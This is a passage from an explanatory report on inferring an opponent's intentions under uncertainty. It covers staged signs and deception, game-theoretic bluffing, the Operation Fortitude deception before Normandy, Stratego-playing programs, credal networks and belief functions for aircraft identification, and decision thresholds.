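The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and the posterior falls to 31 per cent. Both fall only because the opponent now produces the sign more often when not attacking. The sensor works as well as before, and the sign is just as common before real attacks.

| How often a non-attacking opponent stages the sign | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
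| Never | 9 | 69% |
| 5% of the time | 6.4 | 62% |
| 25% | 3 | 43% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 31% |
| Always | 1 | 20% |

An attacker can also hide the sign. If this happens half the time, the sign appears before only 45 per cent of attacks. Combined with staging half the time, this gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9. The sign is then almost useless, because seeing it slightly lowers the probability of attack, to 18 per cent, and not seeing it raises the probability only to 22 per cent.

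An analyst should therefore consider what resources the opponent would need to fake a sign. A few operators can produce radio traffic for a headquarters that does not exist, so when the opponent has a reason to bluff, the analyst should assign heavy traffic alone a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Moving fuel, ammunition and field hospitals for several divisions uses transport that the opponent needs elsewhere, so the opponent is less likely to stage it, though a determined one still may.

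### Beliefs about beliefs

An opponent's decision to stage a sign depends on how it expects the observer to interpret it. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (Milch and Koller, 2013, written around 2000) shows how to represent such beliefs in a Bayesian network. In the paper's example, Iraq may buy anthrax and start developing a missile to carry it. The United States is vaccinating its troops but has not run controlled trials of the vaccine, whereas Iraq may have tested it. To develop the missile, Iraq would have to use an old plant that is prone to fire, and US satellites would see a fire there.

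The model gives both countries the same prior and lists what each has observed at each stage. Each country forms its beliefs by updating that prior on its own observations. The US does not know the result of Iraq's vaccine test, but it can work out how likely each possible result is and what Iraq would believe after it.

The program adds a yes-or-no node for whether Iraq is at least 80 per cent sure that an attack would cause medium or high US casualties. Only two of Iraq's five observations affect the answer, which is yes only if the vaccine fails and Iraq has the missile. With Milch and Koller's illustrative numbers, there is a 16 per cent chance that Iraq holds this belief, rising to 80 per cent if the vaccine is known to fail.

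Nested questions work the same way. To find out whether Iraq expects the US to become 90 per cent sure that Iraq has bought anthrax, the program first creates a node for the US belief, then one for Iraq's belief about that node.

Milch and Koller calculate the probabilities of Iraq's actions from its assumed costs and benefits, rather than having experts supply them. Their program works backwards from the last decision, finding Iraq's best choice for each state of knowledge and giving that choice a probability of 1. In one version, the vaccine has an 80 per cent chance of working, and buying anthrax makes sense only if Iraq has found that the vaccine does not work. A fire at the plant then lowers American confidence in the vaccine, because it suggests that Iraq has found it ineffective.

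That inference relies heavily on Iraq being rational. If the US learned of the purchase directly, the vaccine would be certain to fail under the model. Suppose instead that Iraq would buy anthrax with probability 0.9 if the vaccine fails and 0.1 if it works, perhaps because its test was faulty or it wanted the anthrax for another purpose. The purchase would then raise the probability that the vaccine fails from 20 per cent to only 69 per cent.

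The shared starting point, which economists call the common-prior assumption, is also a strong assumption. It implies that two sides disagree only because they have seen different things, but two staffs with different training may draw different conclusions from the same photograph. Milch and Koller acknowledge this. Dropping the assumption is difficult because a model would then need a distribution over the opponent's possible priors, and perhaps another over what the opponent thinks our priors are, with no obvious place to stop.

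They relax two other assumptions more easily, by adding nodes for whether a country has observed something and for what it prefers. The larger limitation for modeling deception is that only Iraq makes decisions in the model. The US only watches and updates its beliefs, so Iraq cannot adapt its plans to an American strategy for responding to suspicious signs.

### Deception as a game

Game theory covers the case where both sides choose. Suppose the observer in the earlier example can respond to the sign by moving reserves. Moving them loses the observer 1 unit but prevents a loss of 3 units if an attack comes, so it is worthwhile when the probability of attack is above one third. An opponent who is not planning to attack gains if the reserves move unnecessarily, but loses something by staging the sign.

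If such an opponent never staged the sign, seeing it would mean a 69 per cent chance of attack. The observer would then always respond, so staging the sign would become profitable. If the opponent always staged it, seeing it would leave the chance of attack at 20 per cent. The observer would ignore it, and the opponent would waste the money spent on staging.

An equilibrium lies between these extremes, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. At this equilibrium, the opponent stages the sign 44 per cent of the time, which makes the probability of attack after the sign exactly one third. The observer responds just often enough that staging the sign brings the opponent no net gain on average.

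The answer depends on the payoffs, as the next table shows.

| Loss prevented by moving reserves | How often the opponent stages the sign | Probability of attack after the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 16% | 50% |
| 3 units | 44% | 33% |
| 4 units | 72% | 25% |

The prior and the sign are the same in every row, but the probability of attack varies by a factor of two because an opponent can bluff more often against an observer who has more to lose. If staging the sign required the opponent to sacrifice more than it could gain, even against an observer who always responds, the opponent would never do it, and the probability would return to 69 per cent. A sign therefore deserves more weight when faking it requires a large sacrifice.

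To use this result, an analyst has to know both sides' payoffs, including how much the opponent thinks the observer stands to lose, and assume that both sides reason correctly. An opponent who stages signs out of habit, or who misjudges the observer's fears, will stage them at a different rate from the predicted one.

Even with known payoffs and perfect reasoning, a game may have more than one equilibrium. If two enemy columns want to meet and could do so at either a northern or a southern bridge, both going north is an equilibrium, and so is both going south. The analyst cannot tell from the theory alone which bridge to watch. Milch and Koller cite this lack of a unique answer as one reason their model is hard to extend to several decision-makers.

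### The deception before Normandy

In the spring of 1944, German intelligence was trying to work out how many divisions the Allies had in Britain and where they would land. The Allies had chosen Normandy. Their deception plan, Operation Fortitude, was meant to make the Germans expect the main landing further up the coast, in the Pas de Calais, and keep expecting it even after troops had landed in Normandy. A separate part of the plan feigned a threat to Norway.

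The Germans had several sources that looked independent. One was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard working for the British under the codename Garbo. MI5's *Agent GARBO* describes how he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented 27 sub-agents with full life stories, including a Venezuelan in Glasgow and an indiscreet American sergeant. Another was Brutus, a Polish officer. The Germans had recruited him, but he offered his services to MI5 when he reached England.

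German listening posts also picked up Allied radio traffic. Tavares (2001) explains in *Operation Fortitude* that small radio units kept transmitting on behalf of formations that had moved away, and that others imitated formations that had never existed. The Allies used dummy equipment and ship movements less, because few German reconnaissance aircraft got through.

A single British body, the Twenty Committee, coordinated the story. When Brutus confirmed something Garbo had reported, and the radio traffic fitted both, the agreement showed only that the committee had kept its story consistent. The reports were not copies of one another, so a search for repeated wording might have found nothing. According to Tavares, the British controlled every German agent in England by August 1940, partly because German intelligence told new agents to contact those already there.

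A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this kind of dependence matters. Suppose the prior probability of a landing in the Pas de Calais is 50 per cent. A genuine agent reports preparations for that landing with probability 0.8 if it is coming and 0.2 if it is not. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the other side controls *all* the agents, in which case they always point to the wrong place.

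| Agents who all report a landing in the Pas de Calais | Probability if all are certainly genuine | Probability with a 10% chance that all are controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% |
| 3 | 98% | 81% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 75% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 49% |

Once three agents agree on the landing, agreement from more agents makes it less likely. Ten genuine agents would seldom all say the same thing, so complete agreement is a reason to suspect that someone is coordinating them.

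A good record does not remove that suspicion. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in 1942, Garbo wrote to the Germans that a convoy had left the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter had a genuine early postmark, but MI5 had timed it to arrive too late to be useful. The Germans replied that his latest reports were "magnificent". Accurate reports like this one show that an agent can be right, but not that he will be honest when it matters most. A controlled agent is about as likely to send them as a genuine one, because a controller who wants the agent to be trusted will supply them.

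Unlike most deceivers, the British were also reading their opponent's encrypted messages, so they could see which reports the Germans believed and adjust the story. Tavares calls this a "closed loop". The story also matched what the Germans already expected, since Hitler had long thought the Pas de Calais was the most likely landing place.

An independent source might have exposed the deception, but independence did not make a source reliable. The British did not control a German agent in the Iberian Peninsula whom they called Ostro, but he was using rumour and guesswork to make up reports from supposed agents in England. They worried that he might name the right landing area by accident.

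The Germans could also have learned from what the British did not do. In early 1944 the British feared that a German intelligence officer might defect to them and name the agents in England. The Germans would then expect arrests, and if the agents kept transmitting, the obvious explanation would be that the British controlled them.

Tavares reports that German intelligence estimated 55 Allied divisions in England in January 1944, when there were 37, and 79 in May, when there were 52. Allied deception may not account for all of this error. In a review of Anthony Cave Brown's *Bodyguard of Lies*, Bowen repeats, as unconfirmed, a story about the head of the German army's intelligence section for the west. He had learned that another service was halving his estimates before passing them on, so he doubled them. When the halving stopped, the inflated figures went through. The story illustrates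 how an analyst who tries to correct for someone else's distortion can create a new one.

Three days after the landings, Garbo told the Germans that Normandy was a diversion and that the army group in south-east England had not moved. MI5 credits the deception with keeping two armoured and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas de Calais throughout July and August. But MI5 is describing its own success, and the Germans had other reasons to defend that coast, which was closest to England and had launch sites for their new weapons. Bowen thinks calling the deception decisive may be an exaggeration, and notes that bad weather had also made the Germans less vigilant. German estimates and troop movements are strong evidence that German commanders believed the story, but weaker evidence of how the invasion would have gone without it.

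### Concealed pieces in Stratego

The board game Stratego contains a simplified version of this problem. Each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights, so players can bluff about which pieces are strong. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, so no program could consider them all, as some poker programs do with the 1,326 hands an opponent might hold in Texas hold'em.

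*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* explains how Ataraxos, the program that beat Stratego's most decorated player, infers the types of the opponent's hidden pieces. Its developers trained a neural network on games that Ataraxos had played against itself, in which the true arrangement was available. This belief network uses the board and the moves so far to predict the hidden pieces one at a time. Each prediction takes the earlier ones into account because the pieces' types are not independent. If one piece is the flag, for example, none of the others can be.

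Before each move, Ataraxos samples arrangements from the belief network. It simulates play after each candidate move under these arrangements, averages the estimated results and shifts its choice towards the moves that did best. In the match it used 1,000 simulated continuations of up to 40 turns and took about 1.3 seconds per move.

Inferring a piece's type from a move depends on how the opponent would have moved each type. Ataraxos's estimates rest on the assumption that the opponent plays like Ataraxos, but a human may play differently. To help the belief network handle unfamiliar positions, the developers randomly switched off parts of it during training, a standard technique that discourages a network from relying too much on any one pattern.

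The assumption seems to have done little harm. The champion, Pim Niemeijer, knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses, but won only one of 20 games. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. Its unpredictability probably helped, since strong Stratego play requires much randomness. When the developers let the program become predictable too early in training, it often became easy to exploit. These results show that Ataraxos chose good moves, but they don't directly measure how accurate its beliefs were.

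A program can play well without a separate set of beliefs. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an earlier program, DeepNash, that reached human-expert level without searching through possible future moves. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that DeepNash ranked third on the Gravon gaming site. Its network evaluated positions, set up the pieces and chose moves, but had no output for the opponent's hidden pieces. The program in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* also learned from wins and losses in games against itself, and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

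A situation model needs something closer to Ataraxos's belief network, because commanders and analysts have to see the probabilities and question them. But Ataraxos learned its beliefs from millions of games with fixed rules in which both players were trying to win. A military analyst trying to infer an opponent's intentions does not know the opponent's payoffs, and a network trained in a simulator with the wrong payoffs would learn the wrong beliefs.

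## Working without exact probabilities

To infer an opponent's intentions with Bayes' rule, an analyst needs a probability for each intention and for each sign of it. Records can supply these numbers for common events. For rare ones, an expert may be able to give a range but have no reason to prefer any number within it.

Suppose a country has recorded 20 unauthorised flights into protected airspace, none of them hostile (these numbers are invented). If an analyst used the observed rate of zero, no later evidence could raise the probability of a hostile flight. An analyst who begins by treating every rate as equally likely would put the chance that the next flight is hostile at 1 in 22, or 4.5 per cent. A second analyst, whose background knowledge is equivalent to having seen another 100 flights with one hostile among them, would put it at 1 in 120, or 0.8 per cent. If a sign then appears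 that is 20 times as probable for a hostile flight as for a non-hostile one, the first analyst's figure rises to 49 per cent and the second's to 14 per cent, although both started from defensible assumptions.

When exact probabilities are not available, credal sets carry a range of probabilities through the calculation, and belief functions assign some of the weight to groups of possibilities without dividing it among them. Many Bayesians argue that neither is necessary because ordinary probabilities can express the same doubts.

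### Sets of probabilities

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, used when no single one can be justified. The lower probability of a hypothesis is the lowest that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. When a report arrives, the program applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set.

Suppose the prior probability that a flight is hostile is between 1 and 5 per cent, and a particular sign is between 4 and 20 times as probable for a hostile flight as for a harmless one. After the sign is observed, the posterior probability lies between 3.9 per cent, using the lowest prior and ratio, and 51 per cent, using the highest.

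Intervals for competing hypotheses must be consistent with one another. If an expert gives 0 to 10 per cent for "hostile", 10 to 20 for "protest" and 50 to 90 for "lost", the first two can total at most 30 per cent. "Lost" must then be at least 70 per cent, so a program can raise its lower limit from 50 to 70. If the three upper limits added up to less than 100 per cent, no probability distribution would satisfy them, and the expert could be led to accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, as Ramsey described.

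Where some records exist, the imprecise Dirichlet model can turn them into an interval. If n of N past cases were hostile, then:

**lower probability = n ÷ (N + s)**

**upper probability = (n + s) ÷ (N + s)**

The number s is usually 1 or 2, and a larger s gives a wider, more cautious interval. With s = 2, 20 harmless flights give an interval from 0 to 9 per cent, and 200 would narrow it to between 0 and 1 per cent.

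A credal network has the same kind of diagram as a Bayesian network but uses credal sets in place of single distributions, so it amounts to a collection of Bayesian networks. This collection can be very large, since 20 probabilities that can each lie at either end of a range give over a million combinations. Exact calculation is difficult even when the diagram is fairly simple, so large credal networks usually need approximate methods.

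### Aircraft in a Swiss no-fly zone

In *Credal networks for military identification problems*, Antonucci, Brühlmann and colleagues (2007) built a credal network with the Swiss Air Force. Switzerland sets up no-fly zones around events such as the World Economic Forum in Davos, and the air force has to judge why a civil aircraft has entered one. There were too few past cases to estimate the probabilities from.

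The network considers four possible intentions:

- A **renegade** means to use the aircraft as a weapon.
- An **agent provocateur** wants to provoke or demonstrate, and does not want to die.
- An **erroneous intruder** has entered by mistake, for example because of poor flight preparation.
- A **damaged intruder** has a technical emergency.

The last category matters because of the risk of mistaking an aircraft in trouble for an attacker. Antonucci (2008), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Graphical Models*, points out that an electrical failure may switch off a damaged aircraft's instruments, so its pilot may not respond to radio calls.

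Nine observable factors are relevant to the intention: aircraft type, height, changes in height, speed, path, transponder code, and the pilot's reactions to civil controllers, military controllers and an interceptor. The researchers turned the experts' general principles about these factors into probability intervals. One principle was that erroneous intruders are usually light aircraft and are not expected to be airliners.

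For each sensor, the network separates presence from reliability. Having too few ground observers is a problem of presence, because they may miss much of an aircraft's path even on a clear day. If there are plenty of observers but low cloud covers the sky, their reports will be poor, which is a problem of reliability. Both presence and reliability can depend on the aircraft's height, since some cameras and radars work only against low-flying aircraft. Weather and terrain affect only reliability.

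The researchers asked experts to rate a sensor's expected reliability in given conditions as high, medium or low, and to say whether they were unsure of the rating. They asked about presence in the same way, and a fixed table converted each answer into intervals. Asking for dozens of separate probabilities would have been slow and would probably have produced inconsistent answers.

To describe a sensor's mistakes, the experts only had to say which types it might confuse. A television camera might take a light aircraft for a glider or a business jet, but not for a balloon or a helicopter. Antonucci gives these intervals for a good view of a light aircraft:

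| What the camera reports | Probability |
|---|---|
| Light aircraft | 0.9 to 1 |
| Glider | 0 to 0.1 |
| Business jet | 0 to 0.1 |
| Balloon, helicopter or airliner | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 to 0.1 |

In poorer conditions the intervals overlap. With medium reliability and partial presence, they no longer imply that the camera is more likely to report the right type than a similar one, but they still imply that it is more likely to report the right type than a dissimilar one. With low reliability, they imply no order among the types. If the sensor is absent, a missing report has probability 1 whatever the aircraft is, so the analyst learns nothing about the aircraft from it.

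### The helicopter test

The researchers tested the network on a simulated intrusion near a single protected site in the Alps, such as a dam. An agent provocateur flew a helicopter very low, in daylight and broken low cloud, without transmitting an identification code. No interceptors were present, but the other sensors provided fairly good coverage. All four intentions had equal prior probabilities.

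The network gave "renegade" an upper probability of zero. It also ruled out "erroneous intruder", because its upper probability was below the lower probabilities of both "agent provocateur" and "damaged intruder". The network could not distinguish between those two, but this inconclusive result was useful because better height data could resolve it. When the researchers assumed better height sensors, the network correctly identified the agent provocateur.

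The zero for "renegade" deserves more caution. With even priors, Bayes' rule gives zero only if the model treats some part of the evidence as impossible for a renegade, though the program's approximate method might also have introduced an error. The experts entered zeros for combinations they considered impossible, such as a balloon staying at high altitude. If one of those judgements were wrong, the intervals elsewhere in the network would not correct it. For combinations that are only very unlikely, a small upper limit, such as 0.001, would be safer than zero.

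Antonucci reports substantial agreement between the network and the experts, but concedes that he and his colleagues had designed it to match the experts' judgements in these scenarios. The agreement shows that the intervals captured what the experts thought, but it is only weak evidence that the experts were right. *CREDO* (Antonucci, Huber and colleagues, 2013) describes a later program that lets several experts build a credal network from purely qualitative judgements. The developers tried the program on a space security problem in a NATO multinational experiment.

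### When two sensors disagree

Antonucci and his colleagues argue that single probabilities hide the difference between balanced evidence and ignorance. Suppose a ship is equally likely to be a warship or a merchant ship, and two sensors each misidentify either type at most 10 per cent of the time. Let ε be that maximum error. If both sensors report a warship, the lower probability of a warship is:

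(1 − ε)² ÷ (1 − 2ε(1 − ε)) = 0.81 ÷ 0.82 = 98.8 per cent

The upper probability is 100 per cent. (The paper prints the condition on ε as "greater than one half", but this is a misprint. It must be less than one half for agreement to raise the lower probability above 50 per cent.)

If the first sensor reports a merchant ship and the second a warship, the interval runs from 0 to 100 per cent. The 10 per cent limit on errors allows that the first sensor never mistakes a warship for a merchant ship, in which case the ship must be a merchant ship. It also allows that the second never mistakes a merchant ship for a warship, in which case the ship must be a warship. A precise model in which both sensors err exactly 10 per cent of the time would give 50 per cent. When new evidence widens an interval in this way, statisticians call it dilation.

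Antonucci and his colleagues regard the wide interval as a more honest description of the disagreement. They have a point, since a 50 per cent chance based on two conflicting sensors is different from one based on a long record of similar ships. But the interval is this wide only because the model allows for perfect sensors. If ten sensors reported a warship and one reported a merchant ship, the interval would still run from 0 to 100 per cent, because the one that disagreed might be perfect.

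A small minimum error rate changes the result considerably. If every sensor errs between 1 and 10 per cent of the time, two conflicting sensors give a probability interval of 8 to 92 per cent. If ten sensors contradict one, the probability that the ten are right has a lower bound above 99.99 per cent, assuming their errors are independent. Experts should therefore estimate the lowest plausible error rate as well as the highest.

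### Putting weight on groups of possibilities

Some reports support a group of possibilities without favouring any member of it. A radar echo may show that a ship is too large to be a fishing boat but not whether it is a warship or a merchant ship. A belief function can record this directly. To build one, the analyst divides a total weight of 1 among any groups of possibilities, and each group's share is called its mass. To represent complete ignorance, the analyst puts all the mass on the group that contains every possibility.

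The *belief* in a hypothesis is the total mass on groups that lie entirely within it, so it counts only the evidence that definitely supports the hypothesis. Its *plausibility* is the total mass on groups that overlap with it, which includes all the evidence that does not contradict it.

Dempster's rule combines two independent sources. It multiplies each mass from the first source by each mass from the second and gives the product to the possibilities that the two groups share. If they share none, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest:

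**m(A) = the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C whose overlap is exactly A ÷ (1 − K)**

Here K is the total conflict.

In an invented example, the radar assigns 0.7 to "warship or merchant ship" and 0.3 to "any type". A radio intercept assigns 0.5 to "warship", 0.2 to "fishing boat" and 0.3 to "any type". "Warship or merchant ship" and "fishing boat" can't both be true, so K is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The products for a warship are 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which add up to 0.50. Dividing by 1 − K = 0.86 gives a belief of 0.58 that the ship is a warship.

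| Type | Belief | Plausibility | Probability for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Merchant ship | 0 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Fishing boat | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The last column comes from the *pignistic transformation*, which divides each group's mass equally among its members. Users of belief functions often apply it at the end because they need ordinary probabilities to compare the expected results of different actions.

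### An evidential network for air defence

In *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues used belief functions to estimate the threat from an unknown aircraft on a scale from 0 to 10. Their network has 13 variables, including whether the aircraft answers an identification query correctly and whether it is following a filed flight plan.

The network can accept expert rules that have a range of confidence. In one of the paper's rules, an aircraft that fails to answer the query is non-friendly in 10 to 30 per cent of cases. This range becomes a mass of 0.1 on "non-friendly", 0.7 on "friendly" and 0.2 on "either". The belief that a silent aircraft is non-friendly is therefore 0.1 and the plausibility is 0.3, which preserves the expert's range.

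The 13 variables have 2,661,120 joint configurations, and belief functions can in principle put mass on any group of them. When the researchers tried to combine everything at once, their computer had not finished after 48 hours. A local method took 3 to 5 seconds. It combines only the pieces of information that involve one variable, removes that variable, and repeats until only the threat level remains. The largest group of variables it handled had 385 configurations with one order of removal and 1,155 with another. When one input changes, the program recalculates only the steps that depend on it.

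The local method gives the same answer as the full calculation and is fast enough to make belief functions practical at this scale. However, a similar method exists for Bayesian networks, so speed is not a reason to prefer belief functions to probabilities.

All the inputs were hypothetical. The network gave a high threat level when every input pointed to a high threat, and a low level when every input pointed to a low one. In a third example, nine pieces of evidence arrived one after another, and the estimate gradually settled around level 8. These tests show that the program follows its rules, but they don't test whether the rules are right. One rule adds a score of up to 6 for hostile intent to a score of up to 4 for capability, so a highly capable aircraft with no hostile intent scores 4 out of 10.

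With no evidence, the network put all its mass on the set of all 11 threat levels, which represents ignorance. The pignistic transformation then gave each level the same probability. A Bayesian starting from a uniform prior would have reached the same result, so the distinction between ignorance and equal probabilities is lost when someone has to make a decision.

Equal division also depends on how the designer lists the possibilities. If the list is "warship", "merchant ship" and "fishing boat", total ignorance gives a warship a probability of one third. Splitting merchant ships into tankers and cargo ships lowers this to one quarter. The air-defence network has a similar problem. Its top level of hostile intent requires all five warning signs. That level would have a probability of 1 in 32 if each sign independently had an even chance of being present, but dividing total ignorance equally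 among the seven levels of intent gives it 1 in 7.

In *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, Hammond (2017) adapted the same program for the Australian defence department to assess threats to a ship. He expects evidential networks to give more realistic results because they can represent ignorance, but calls them "significantly more mathematically complex". The software also needed more development, including a graphical interface.

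### Identifying aircraft whose tracks have crossed

*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) describes work at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory that uses the transferable belief model, a variant of belief functions that Philippe Smets introduced in 1990. The model keeps conflict between sources and treats it as weight on "none of the listed possibilities", which allows for the chance that the list is incomplete.

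Farrell arranges the possible identities in a hierarchy, such as aircraft, then military aircraft, then fixed-wing military aircraft. The model can use both sensors that only distinguish aircraft from ships and sensors that recognise particular types. The program displays the most concise description that doesn't lose too much information. If the evidence cannot separate several types of military aircraft, the operator sees "military aircraft" instead of a list of types with similar probabilities.

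His main example concerns two tracks that cross. Before the crossing, track 1 has a mass of 0.9 on "military" and 0.1 on "civilian", and track 2 has the reverse. Afterwards nobody knows which is which. The model gives both tracks a mass of 0.09 on "military", 0.09 on "civilian" and 0.82 on "either", so each is 50 per cent likely to be military. A sensor then gets a clear view of track 2 and assigns 0.9 to "civilian" and 0.1 to "military". The probability that track 2 is civilian returns to 90 per cent.

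This is much better than leaving the old labels in place, which Farrell says would give each track a 50 per cent chance of being mislabelled. But an ordinary probability model that keeps both possible matches, as multiple hypothesis tracking does, gives the same 50 and 90 per cent. It also uses the new view of track 2 to update the probability that track 1 is military, which rises from 50 to 76 per cent. Farrell wants his system to make this kind of inference too. The benefit in this example comes from recording that the tracks may have been swapped, which either method can do.

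### Zadeh's example

In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised a well-known objection to Dempster's rule. In Farrell's version, one doctor thinks a patient's headaches are 99 per cent likely to come from migraine and 1 per cent from a stroke. A second doctor thinks they are 99 per cent likely to come from allergies and 1 per cent from a stroke. Stroke is the only diagnosis they share, and the rule multiplies their beliefs in it to get 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. It then discards the remaining 0.9999 as conflict and scales up what is left, which gives stroke a belief of 100 per cent, although both doctors considered it very unlikely.

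Farrell proposes keeping the conflict. The transferable belief model then gives 0.01 per cent to "stroke" and 99.99 per cent to "none of these". This is a useful warning that something is wrong, but 99.99 per cent is too high to take literally, because one of the doctors may have made a mistake, in which case the patient could well have migraine or allergies.

Bayes' rule also gives a stroke 100 per cent if the doctors' figures are treated as likelihoods, as Farrell notes. The problem is that the first doctor has ruled out allergies completely and the second has ruled out migraine, which leaves only a stroke. Doctors can rarely justify such certainty. If each moves 0.1 percentage points from their own favoured diagnosis to the other's, Bayes' rule with even priors gives a stroke 4.8 per cent, and migraine and allergies 47.6 per cent each.

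Users of belief functions can make a similar repair by *discounting* the sources. If each doctor has a 10 per cent chance of being unreliable, they move 10 per cent of each doctor's mass to "any of the three". Dempster's rule then gives belief of about 47 per cent each to migraine and allergies and 1 per cent to a stroke, and leaves about 5 per cent on "any of the three".

The example is therefore a good argument against treating sources as infallible, but it doesn't show that Dempster's rule is worse than Bayes' rule. Similarly, if one sensor rules out "airliner" and another rules out "fighter", an identification system could make an unlikely third type appear certain. A designer can guard against this by avoiding unjustified zeros, including an "other" category, and alerting the operator whenever the sensors strongly conflict.

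### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians can represent doubt about a probability by giving the probability itself a distribution, which also reflects how much evidence they have. In the no-fly example, the first analyst began by treating every rate of hostile flights as equally likely, and after 20 harmless flights estimated 4.5 per cent. A third analyst might also estimate 4.5 per cent, but from a record of 2,200 flights of which 100 were hostile. If the next flight is hostile, the first analyst's estimate rises to 2 in 23, or 8.7 per cent, while the third's barely changes.

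The same approach can deal with conflicting sensors. Suppose each sensor has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, a faulty sensor answers at random, and a working one is right 99 per cent of the time. When two sensors disagree, the ship is still 50 per cent likely to be a warship, but the chance that at least one sensor is faulty rises from 19 to 86 per cent. That rise gives the crew a reason to check the equipment, which they would not get from an interval of 0 to 100 per cent.

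Someone also has to justify the new distribution, and experts who cannot defend a particular base rate may not be able to defend a distribution over base rates either. Averaging can also hide a disagreement. If one expert says 1 per cent and another says 5, a Bayesian who trusts them equally will use 3, and a commander who sees only that figure will not know that the experts disagreed.

Sensitivity analysis addresses this by repeating the calculation with different inputs. The analyst has to vary the inputs together, because varying one at a time can understate the range of results. In the earlier example, the prior was between 1 and 5 per cent and the likelihood ratio was between 4 and 20. Holding the prior at 2 per cent and varying only the ratio gives posteriors from 7.5 to 29 per cent. Holding the ratio at 9 and varying only the prior gives 8 to 32 per cent. Varying both gives the full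 range of 3.9 to 51 per cent.

A sensitivity analysis that tries every combination of input values gives the same interval as a credal set. The two approaches differ mainly in how analysts use that interval. A Bayesian uses it to check a single best estimate, while the user of a credal set may decline to give one.

Declining to give an exact probability makes it harder to decide how to act. An interval from 3.9 to 51 per cent could justify either routine monitoring or an urgent warning, depending on the decision threshold. A commander can plan for the worst case, but this means choosing the upper end of the interval, and doing so every time would produce many false alarms.

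### When each method is worth its cost

For most situation models, ordinary probabilities with a joint sensitivity analysis seem the best starting point. They are easier to explain than the alternatives, and engineers can measure many of the inputs, such as a sensor's error rate. If the recommended action stays the same across the whole range of inputs tested, a more elaborate method would add little. A crew with three minutes to identify an aircraft has little use for a probability interval too wide to settle whether it is hostile, unless the interval helps them choose a check they can make in that time.

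A credal network is more attractive when experts can rank possibilities but cannot give numbers, several inputs are uncertain, and there is time to collect more evidence. Planning a no-fly zone meets all three conditions. Antonucci and his colleagues suggest running the network on simulated intrusions before an event to see which combination of sensors works best. An undecided answer is useful at that stage because the planners can still add a height-finding radar.

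Belief functions are most useful when reports describe groups at different levels of detail and there is no sound basis for dividing the weight within a group. For example, they can combine a report of "some kind of aircraft" with a report of a particular radar. If good base rates exist, a Bayesian model can handle the same reports by giving every member of the group the same likelihood, and the base rates then provide a sound basis for dividing the weight. Where base rates are missing, analysts can use a display of belief and plausibility to see how much of the answer rests on evidence. If the display shows only the final probability, they lose that information, and the extra mathematics is hard to justify.

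## Acting on uncertain beliefs and reporting them

A commander's choice of action depends on both how likely a hypothesis is and how serious each possible mistake would be, so two commanders who agree on the probability can reasonably act differently. It therefore helps to separate belief from decision by having analysts estimate the probability and the person responsible for the decision weigh the consequences of mistakes.

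An analyst who thinks an attack is 15 per cent likely might report 40 per cent because missing an attack would be terrible. If the commander has already decided to act on a low probability for the same reason, the harm of a missed attack is counted twice. Labels can also mix belief with decision. "Unknown, assumed enemy", the first label the *Vincennes* crew gave Flight 655, describes how to treat an aircraft, but a reader could easily take it for evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

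### The decision threshold

Suppose a submarine may have entered a northern bay, and a headquarters must decide whether to send its only patrol aircraft to look for it. If the aircraft goes and the submarine is elsewhere, nobody is watching the southern approaches, and we assign this a loss of 50 units (all the numbers here are invented). If the aircraft stays and the submarine is in the bay, the loss is only 10, because other sensors will probably find the submarine later. The right choice has zero loss in either case.

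Let p be the probability that the submarine is in the bay, W the cost of acting wrongly and M the cost of failing to act. Then:

Expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × W

Expected cost of waiting = p × M

Acting is better when (1 − p) × W is less than p × M. Adding p × W to both sides gives W < p × (W + M), so the rule is:

**act when p > W ÷ (W + M)**

Here the threshold is 50 ÷ 60, or 83 per cent. If the probability is 60 per cent, sending the aircraft has an expected loss of 0.4 × 50 = 20 and waiting has one of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The headquarters should therefore wait, even though the submarine is probably in the bay. If the two losses were swapped, the threshold would be 17 per cent and the headquarters should send the aircraft.

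The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. A staff that cannot put a figure on either mistake may still agree that one is about five times as bad as the other. The threshold also determines whether a rough estimate is good enough. In the no-fly example, the range of 3.9 to 51 per cent would not need narrowing with a threshold of 83 per cent, because the whole range is below it, but it would with a threshold of 17 per cent, which falls inside the range.

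The rule requires measuring all losses on one scale, which is hard when one mistake kills people and the other misses an opportunity. It also doesn't determine whether an action is lawful. When there are more than two options, the headquarters has to compare the expected loss of each, and often one of the options is to look again before deciding.

### What another look is worth

At 60 per cent, a perfect observation would cut the expected loss from 6 to 0. The headquarters should therefore accept a loss of at most 6 units, whether in fuel, risk or delay, to get one.

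| Probability that the submarine is in the bay | Expected cost of sending | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice | Most that a perfect observation is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 2 | Wait | 2 |
| 60% | 20 | 6 | Wait | 6 |
| 83% | 8.3 | 8.3 | Either | 8.3 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 9.5 | Send | 2.5 |

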